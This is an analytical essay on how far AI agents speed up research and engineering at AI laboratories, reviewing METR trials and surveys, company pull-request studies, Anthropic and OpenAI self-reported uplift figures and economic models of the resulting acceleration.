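Running more agents stops helping when people have to check the results. Suppose an agent works for a hours on a task, and a person then needs r hours to check the result and set the next task. The other agents keep working in the meantime, so one person can keep

(a + r)/r

agents busy. If a task takes an agent two hours and a person 15 minutes, the limit is nine agents, which together finish four tasks an hour. A tenth agent would only lengthen the queue.

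A better model might work for eight hours on each task. If the person still needed 15 minutes per task, the limit would rise to 33 agents per person. If checking four times as much work took four times as long, the limit would stay at nine. More agents are therefore useful only if the work per task grows faster than the checking time.

At nine agents per person, 30,000 agents would need about 3,300 full-time reviewers. Anthropic's staff must therefore spend much less time per task than in this example, or leave much of the review to automated checks. Other figures from the company suggest that it uses automated checks, at least for security. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

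Automated quality checking is less advanced. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The mathematical tests show how much the method of checking matters. When Astra failed 172 times on the Erdős problems, nobody had to read the failed proofs, because Lean rejects a faulty proof automatically. In First Proof, a project that asks for proofs in ordinary language, 39 AI submissions occupied a pool of thirty expert referees, with two or three for each submission. A laboratory's compute could be a large advantage in research that a computer can score, as it can the Erdős problems. Making training code run faster without changing its results is one example.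 Deciding whether a surprising experimental result is real is more like First Proof, because it depends more on expert judgment.

### How much of this customers can buy

There is a good case that this part of the gap is small. The main coding agents are commercial products. Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code, and so do many other people. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI announced in September that it would sell Astra through ChatGPT, its API and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. Anyone who pays can use the same model with the same memory settings.

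Large customers can also run many agents. Ten agents at $16 an hour each cost $160 an hour, about what METR assumes for a skilled engineer. A company could therefore give an engineer ten agents by doubling what it spends on that engineer, and ten is more than one person can supervise in the example above. A laboratory that provided a hundred would gain little unless it could also check their work faster.

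METR learned at Anthropic that most of the acceleration now comes from AI assisting researchers, and The Indian Express also describes the models as research assistants. Any well-funded outside team can copy a set-up in which a researcher works with a few agents.

The argument's weakness is that it describes what customers could do, while studies measure what participants actually do. It also depends on people continuing to check the work. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and work that needs no human attention would not be limited to nine agents per person. A laboratory with 30,000 agents would then have a large advantage over a customer with ten.

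These advantages probably add little to what a well-equipped customer gets for ordinary programming. They could add a great deal to research that a computer can score, but it is not public how much of a laboratory's work is of that kind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computing power. Both measures would help here, because a laboratory that relied heavily on parallel agents would spend more on compute relative to salaries, and its staff would spend more of the day reviewing.

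METR's evaluators saw Anthropic's spending on agents over time, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that it did so because details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

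## What outside studies have tested

Nearly all outside studies of AI's effect on technical work look at programmers. Some are trials that randomly assign when a person may use AI. Others count the code a company's engineers produce, or ask workers how much faster they think AI makes them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that studies of how AI affects human performance increasingly inform decisions about governing and deploying frontier AI, so an outdated result can mislead the people making those decisions as well as researchers.

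### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best-known experiment is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took two hours on average. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI on it. Because they described the tasks beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive just by leading them to write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces.

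On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

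Becker and colleagues list five likely causes of the slowdown. One is over-optimism about AI. Developers could choose whether to use it, so it should have slowed them down only if they misjudged when to use it. They also knew their projects very well, after working on them for five years on average, which left AI less to add. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on. Its output was also unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what AI produced.

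Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people on the same projects. Their result is out of date as a measure of AI tools, but it still shows how badly people can judge their own speed.

### How selection effects distorted the follow-up

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR published the results on 24 February 2026. AI changed the time per task by an estimated −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). These estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04, but both intervals include a slowdown.

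METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because of selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those that stay out. Such distortions could enter this trial at several stages.

The trial first ran into trouble with recruitment, because participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI and a growing share of developers refused to, even for pay. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably lost many of those AI helps most.

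The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take four hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 75% on the other two, or 23% overall. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of a trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

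Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unfinished tasks have no completion time, so if developers abandoned the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining tasks made working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents that run in parallel caused a different problem. Developers who used them often worked on something else while they waited, and some told METR that they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. For example, a developer might use agents to finish two tasks in two hours when each would have taken two hours by hand. The real speedup is 2x, but a developer who logs two hours for each task will appear to have gained nothing. METR named parallel work as one of two reasons this kind of trial has become unreliable.

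### Why METR reads the result as a lower bound

When developers refuse to take part or hold back tasks, the study loses cases in which they expect AI to help a lot. If their expectations are even roughly right, the remaining cases understate the average gain, so METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound for these developers. METR adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. But the missing developers are probably the most active AI users, the outsiders who most resemble a laboratory's staff.

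This kind of lower bound accounts only for bias. Chance could still have made the 18% too large, since the returning group had just ten people. The flaws also don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have refused because of the money rather than because AI helped them so much. Others said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

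In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the selection of tasks and developers could affect the measured time savings. Across all the published data, AI saved about 6% of the time, with savings of 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then supposed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall saving to roughly 20%.

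That figure depends on the gains the trial could still observe. Finishing a 20-hour task in two hours saves 90% of the time, far more than the best developer in the data achieved. If such tasks made up a third of the hours someone's work would take without AI, and AI saved 6% on the rest, the overall saving would be about 34%. Nobody knows the real share, and the trial can't measure it because developers kept those tasks out.

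METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to take part. It is also considering assigning tasks instead of letting developers choose them. This would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the tasks would be less like their real work. METR could also randomise by person, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the holding back of tasks, but even more developers would refuse to take part.

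### Surveys and transcripts, which probably overstate the gain

METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and a METR researcher compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent. By this measure, the work went about 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person.

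The researcher calls this range a soft upper bound on the staff's real uplift because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help and for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one person, such extra work made up about 47% of the estimated time in the sample METR checked by hand. The model also tended to estimate longer times than people did. The person with the highest figure kept at least 2.3 main agents running on average, against 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. This is some evidence that a trial with one task at a time misses part of the gain, unless the extra tasks that parallel agents make possible are worth little.

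METR's survey, run from February to April 2026, covered a wider range of work. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Their median answers were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, far above anything in the trials. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

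Selection probably raises these figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR reviewed seven people who, on two questions, had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

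Developers in that trial believed that their uplift was 1.25 when it was about 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's 3x by the same factor gives a crude corrected speed gain of about 2x. But people may misjudge a large gain quite differently from a small loss, and the survey's respondents were using much better tools than the developers in the trial.

### A company that set out to double its output

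Company records cover everyone who works there, so they avoid the problem of people who refuse to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized software company. They cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit how much AI its engineers used. They mainly used Cursor and, from mid-2025, Claude Code.

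Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. This raw rise includes changes that would have affected the whole company anyway. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months, which gave their main estimate, a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods are too strict because they attribute the company's rapid rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

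Developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI, an estimated 1.51 times as much after three months, and 1.99 times as much after nine. There is little sign that they gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. Lines of code changed per developer rose about 2.2-fold, well short of the eightfold rise at Anthropic that METR analysed, though Anthropic's baseline goes back to 2021.

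A pull request is only a unit of code. He and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound for the industry because the company was so favourable to AI. That caveat matters less when comparing the company with frontier laboratories, which also have enthusiastic staff and large AI budgets.

Microsoft's figures are lower. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of the company's engineers between 5 January and 29 April 2026. Those who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Microsoft's engineers already had GitHub Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to existing AI tools. The gain over working without AI could be larger.

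### Study delay

A study of public tools starts out behind the laboratories by the release lag. Fieldwork, analysis and writing then take months, while the laboratories keep improving their models. The study delay is the time from fieldwork to publication. If the participants use the best public model, then on the day of publication

distance behind the laboratory = release lag + study delay.

The table lists the main studies and, for each, the stronger models that laboratories had by the time it was published. Laboratories rarely say which models their staff used in a given month, so the last column relies partly on model release dates. METR's survey report builds on its May 2026 note about speed and value, so the report was probably published no earlier than that month.

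| Study | People | Tasks and AI tools | Fieldwork; publication | Result | Stronger models in laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | 246 tasks in their own projects; mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | February–June 2025; July 2025 | 19% more time per task | Claude 4, on sale since May; GPT-5, released in August |
| METR, follow-up trial | 57 open-source developers | Over 800 tasks in their own projects; newer tools, including agents | From August 2025; 24 February 2026 | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) | Opus 4.6, which staff used before its release on 5 February; probably an early Mythos Preview |
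| METR, transcripts | 7 METR staff | Everyday work with Claude Code | January 2026; 17 February 2026 | 1.5 to 13 times faster, a soft upper bound | As for the follow-up trial |
| METR, survey | 349 technical workers | Their own work; half regularly used Claude Code | February–April 2026; May 2026 or later | Medians of 3x for speed and 1.4x–2x for value | Mythos Preview |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers | Everyday work; Claude Code and Copilot CLI | January–April 2026; July 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests | Mythos Preview; Anthropic's Model 2, which finished training in July |
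| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company | Everyday work; mainly Cursor and Claude Code | January 2024–April 2026; July 2026 | 2.09 times the pull requests; 1.46 times in the main estimate | As for the Microsoft study |

The midpoint of the fieldwork in METR's first trial was around mid-April 2025, about three months before publication. If the release lag was already two months, as METR estimated for early 2026, the best unreleased models were about five months ahead of the trial's tools when the paper came out. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it becomes about 2.4 times as long in five months (2^(5/4)), compared with 1.4 times as long over the release lag alone.

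The effect on uplift is probably smaller. In METR's survey, the reported gain in value rose from 1.3x to 2x in the year to March 2026. At that rate, five months would raise it by about 20%. The estimate is rough because it relies on people's memories of how much AI helped them a year earlier.

The study delay can be longer than the release lag. The midpoint of Microsoft's data was in early March 2026, about four months before publication. The first tasks in METR's follow-up were six months old when METR reported the results, and its estimate combines results from the tools of August 2025 and later ones. The company study has more recent data for its final month, April 2026, but showing how the gain grew took more than two years of records.

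METR published its transcript analysis within seven weeks of the first session it covered. The short timeline limited its precision, since the analysis had only one month of data from seven people and estimated a speedup anywhere between 1.5 and 13 times.

Results also continue to be cited as the tools they measured age. In July 2026, He and colleagues compared their findings with the 19% slowdown, which came from tools that were by then more than a year old. They reasonably treated it as a result from mature projects, but a reader who took it as a current figure would be far out of date.

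### What would change if participants had the laboratories' models

If METR repeated its first trial with a laboratory's best unreleased model, developers would probably lose much less time to the model's errors. In 2025, 56% of the trial's developers said they often had to make major changes to AI's code. Becker and colleagues expected more reliable or faster models to help, along with better prompts, better scaffolds and more computing power. Participants in the repeated trial would have a more reliable model, but they would still lack the laboratory's scaffolds and inference compute.

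AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they already knew well, and familiarity would remain a factor in laboratories because researchers there are also experts on their own code. A stronger model might overcome that disadvantage, but it would lack the reasons behind old decisions unless someone had written them down.

Work would also still need checking, and the need could become more pressing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, so quality did not drop suddenly, though slower damage could have gone unnoticed.

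Larger datasets point to the same bottleneck. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on an MIT and Wharton study of over 100,000 GitHub developers. Agents that write code alongside the developer raised pull requests by 65% but software releases by only 20%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of more than 700 companies. After the companies introduced agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the time to merge one rose by 49% and the rate at which teams closed planned tasks did not change significantly. A more reliable model would reduce the checking needed for each change, but it would also produce more changes to check.

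None of these studies can isolate the effect of a better model. He et al. tried to separate the effect of three Claude releases from the effect of practice, but could not, because developers were already using AI more every month when each model was released. When they tested an invented release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Some of the gain over nine months therefore probably came from practice, which outsiders would not get just by receiving a stronger model. Laboratory staff who use models before their release start practising earlier.

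If more developers refuse to work without AI as it improves, selection effects would be worse in a trial with an unreleased model, which would lose even more of the people and tasks that gain the most. METR expects this to happen with public models too. The study delay would also remain, because the laboratory would have trained a better model by the time the results came out.

These studies also provide little evidence about work other than programming. METR included researchers in its survey, but its trials left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code, and a count of pull requests omits design, meetings and mentoring. Giving participants a stronger model would not show how much AI helps someone decide which experiment to run.

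## What the laboratories report about their own speedup

The laboratories can study their own researchers doing AI research with models that nobody else has. Anthropic and OpenAI published several figures for their own speedup in 2026. These range from about 1.3 to 12, partly because they measure quite different things.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has repeatedly asked staff how much more productive its models make them. The answers have risen with each model.

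| Model | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 staff | Mean of 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| Mythos Preview (March 2026) | 130 staff | Median of 4x |
| Mythos 5 (mid-2026) | Not public | About 6x |
| Newest internal model (October 2026) | Informal Slack polls and interviews | About 12x |

The Indian Express reports that staff estimated their average gain at around 12 times in October, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That implies a gain of about 6 times with Mythos 5. Infobae gives 12 as the highest estimate rather than the average, which would make the typical answer lower.

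The rows are hard to compare because Anthropic moved from a mean to a median and then to casual polls. The choice of average matters a lot. LessWrong user wunan cites an earlier system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x but a mean above 3x.

Anthropic also doubts the answers. It thinks the true figure for Mythos Preview is a bit below 4x, according to The Decoder. Todd describes another internal survey, in which one of 18 researchers thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

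### Why self-reports run high

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. Its reviewers criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers cited METR's earlier research showing that such answers are poor estimates of people's real gains. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

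The mean uplift for Opus 4.6 comes from only 16 estimates, so a single answer can shift it noticeably. Removing the highest estimate, a gain of 700% (8x), lowers the mean from 2.52x to about 2.15x.

The question's framing matters because "how much more productive are you?" has several reasonable answers. Redwood Research points out that staff might compare the time this week's work took with the time it would have taken without AI. That comparison gives the uplift on new tasks, which overstates the gain when people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic found in an earlier study of its staff that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed small annoyances that people would typically have put off.

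Staff estimating their speedup might also be thinking of how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's leadership estimates that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, including scripts and experiments. People still decide what to build and check the results, so this isn't a tenfold speedup.

Redwood's own guess of about 1.55 was for serial labour acceleration, which covers everything staff do. For research engineering alone, it guessed about 1.75. It also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Redwood said that if the 4x were real by this definition, it would cut its median forecast for fully automated coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

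Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. It also suggested surveying employees who understand the different kinds of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample, and ideally having an outside group run the survey.

The 1.55 figure is not a measurement. The sceptics may have been too cautious. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the formula in Redwood's model, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. By autumn, Anthropic's own estimate was higher.

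METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much people gain from a better model when someone else tracks their time. In the pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times faster.

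Anthropic covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one system card, so its staff surveys can be roughly compared with METR's pilot. Self-reported uplift rose from about 2.5 with Opus 4.6 to about 6 with Mythos 5, a factor of 2.4. METR measured a smaller factor, even though its task probably suits AI unusually well, because anyone can check whether a script runs faster. But the pilot tested only one task, and the surveys are too imprecise for the difference to mean much.

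### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also counts the code its staff merge. The amount merged per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

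Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa notes that the figure is an average, total code divided by the number of contributors. A few very prolific people could therefore account for much of the rise. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In July Kwa estimated the true gain with a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, in which research output Y depends on the amount of code q_n and the amount of other work q_o:

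Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor M and other work stays the same, research output grows by

U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift U is about 2.83. This depends on five assumptions:

- A line of code merged in 2026 is as useful as a line written before 2025.
- Researchers used to spend half their time on coding, which is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable.
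- AI does not speed up anything except coding.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.
- Extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, to the degree that the formula implies.

The third assumption makes the estimate too low if AI also helps with reading, writing or planning. If AI makes that other work 1.3 times faster, U rises to 3.22.

Kwa tested the last assumption with a more general formula, in which a parameter σ sets how easily code and other work can replace each other. Setting σ = 0 gives the fixed ratio, which an eightfold rise in code rules out, and setting σ = 1 gives Cobb-Douglas.

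| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent on coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, researchers soon have all the code they need and move to other work, so only an enormous coding speedup could have produced eight times the code. A much smaller speedup is enough when σ is high, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding. The uplift is almost the same either way. This is partly luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code output grows about 7.4-fold (e²), and 8 is close to that.

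The share of time spent on coding matters much more. The uplift is exactly 2 if β is one third, and 4.3 if it is 0.7. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after AI.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than code that has to be right. This gave an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. His overall estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5, counting only the gain from coding agents.

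### Whether a line of code still means the same thing

Most of the disagreement is about the first assumption, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa found that the ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who finished tasks both with and without AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. With the middle estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

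Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and he has heard that newer models are not much wordier. Most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 should therefore reflect more functionality.

More functionality does not always mean more research. Kwa's colleagues at METR now produce a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Poor code may also need repairs, which add to the count. Researchers may do too much coding with AI because they enjoy it, which would break the assumption that they divide their time well.

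Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. He suggests AI code might be 1.5 times longer and about half of it might have very little value. Eight times as much code would then contain about 2.7 times as much useful code, and with β = 0.5 the uplift would be about 1.6, close to Redwood's guess. Rush also objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

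Even Kwa's 2.5 would speed up the whole laboratory by a factor of only about 1.44 in Redwood's model.

### A check that outsiders can repeat

OpenAI develops Codex, its coding agent, in a public repository, so anyone can see the code its engineers merge. Epoch AI used this code to estimate how much the engineers produce in a day. It had three AI models read each pull request and estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to write it alone, without AI. It took the middle estimate for each pull request and added up the hours for each engineer on each day.

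The analysis covers 41 core contributors from April 2025 to June 2026. The table gives the share of their active days with at least 12 or 24 hours of estimated work.

| Quarter | Active days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

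The 2.0% for the first quarter is only two days, so the last quarter of 2025 is a better starting point. Since then, the share of days with over 24 hours' worth of work has risen about eightfold. The rise began in the quarter when Anthropic's code output per person more than doubled.

On three quarters of active days in the latest quarter, the judges estimated less than 12 hours of work, well below the 32 hours' worth that an engineer would produce by getting four times as much done in an eight-hour day. Some engineers may well have produced that much, since the repository leaves out design, meetings and any work on private code.

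Other errors could push the estimates up. Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. The judges also disagree about scale, and on the median pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The trend is more reliable than the level, because the same judges read the code from every quarter.

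Anyone can rerun the analysis, since the code is public and Epoch AI published its prompt. But the contributors build a product, and their work may differ a lot from designing and running experiments.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. By Anthropic's ratings, the share that Claude "leads", with people supervising, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders cannot check the ratings.

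Todd extrapolated the company's data and expected Claude to lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projected dates depend on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% in six months reaches 50% in about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026.

The index does not measure speedup. If the 26% is a share of the work people used to do, that share no longer takes any of their time, and AI does not help with the rest, then the bottleneck formula gives an uplift of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because AI helps with work that people still lead. It could also be lower, because supervision takes time and Claude may lead some work that nobody would have done before.

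### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much of the published evidence is about how heavily staff use agents. OpenAI reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at list prices, and that agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Fortune (2026) adds that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

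eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that more agent time does not mean equally more science, and that researchers also had much more computing power for experiments by then. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in.

The spending figures may also reflect the release lag. The median researcher's daily use stayed at about $150 into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that the jump came when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it five or six weeks before customers did. Part of the jump may come from Astra's higher price, which nearly doubled the cost of the same work in Epoch AI's mathematics tests.

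OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from 18 November, gives success rates for agents working alone on researchers' real tasks. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate.

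A simple calculation turns these rates into a rough uplift. Suppose someone gives an agent a task that takes h hours by hand, spends c hours on instructions and checking, and does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average time is

c + (1 − p)h.

A three-hour task with 15 minutes of instructions and checking takes about 2.6 hours at March's success rate and about 1.9 at October's, so the uplift rises from 1.17 to 1.6. For a six-hour task it rises from 1.1 to 1.45. Researchers can often rescue a failed attempt, so the real gain on such tasks may be larger. But they probably also delegate the tasks that suit agents best, so the gain across all their work could be smaller.

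Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the same data to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate AI's abilities. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while METR's benchmark puts Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Real tasks are also vaguer than benchmark tasks.

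Naam's figures are good evidence against near-term full automation but much weaker evidence against a sizeable speedup today. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time falls far short of his 80% standard but still saves time in the example above, because checking its work is quick.

### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents.

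These answers imply much smaller gains than Anthropic's surveys do. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, using agents is equivalent to having about 1.67 times as many staff. Redwood calls this parallel labour acceleration and considers it much less valuable than serial acceleration.

The answer about computing power allows a second estimate. In Redwood's formula, a team with 70% of its compute does research as fast as before if its staff work X times faster, where

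X^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1.

This gives an X of about 1.34, or about 1.2 or 2.3 with Redwood's alternative exponents. If agents really made staff four times as fast, then by the central formula those staff should be willing to give up about 82% of their compute.

The question may have elicited more careful answers than "how much faster are you?" because it made people weigh AI against something they need. But some respondents may have assumed that they would still have older agents, in which case their answers would understate the gain over having no AI. Staff may also dislike choosing to give up colleagues.

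Another poll points to a larger gain. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a 2024 model plus a mid-career engineer to help them. That suggests the new model is worth more than one extra engineer per researcher.

The same update reports where researchers said the main ideas behind recent models came from. They credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

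Progress in OpenAI's models has sped up much less than progress in Anthropic's. On OpenAI's own version of the ECI, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI puts the industry's gain at 14 points a year since late 2024, a period that overlaps with OpenAI's, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17% faster.

### Anthropic's estimates of its own pace

Anthropic said in April that AI's effect on its research speed was "well short of" a doubling and mostly confined to engineering. The public version of its August risk report put the speedup below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was only just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

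The later system cards base their speedup figures on the pace of improvement in the models. The September card for Opus 5.5 reports a speedup of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 reports about 1.7.

These estimates offer a check on the staff polls. In Redwood's model, a speedup of 1.7 requires staff to work about 3.7 times faster, if AI caused all the acceleration. Staff working 12 times faster would speed up the laboratory by a factor of almost 3. The October polls therefore look far too high, unless Redwood's model gives labour far too much weight.

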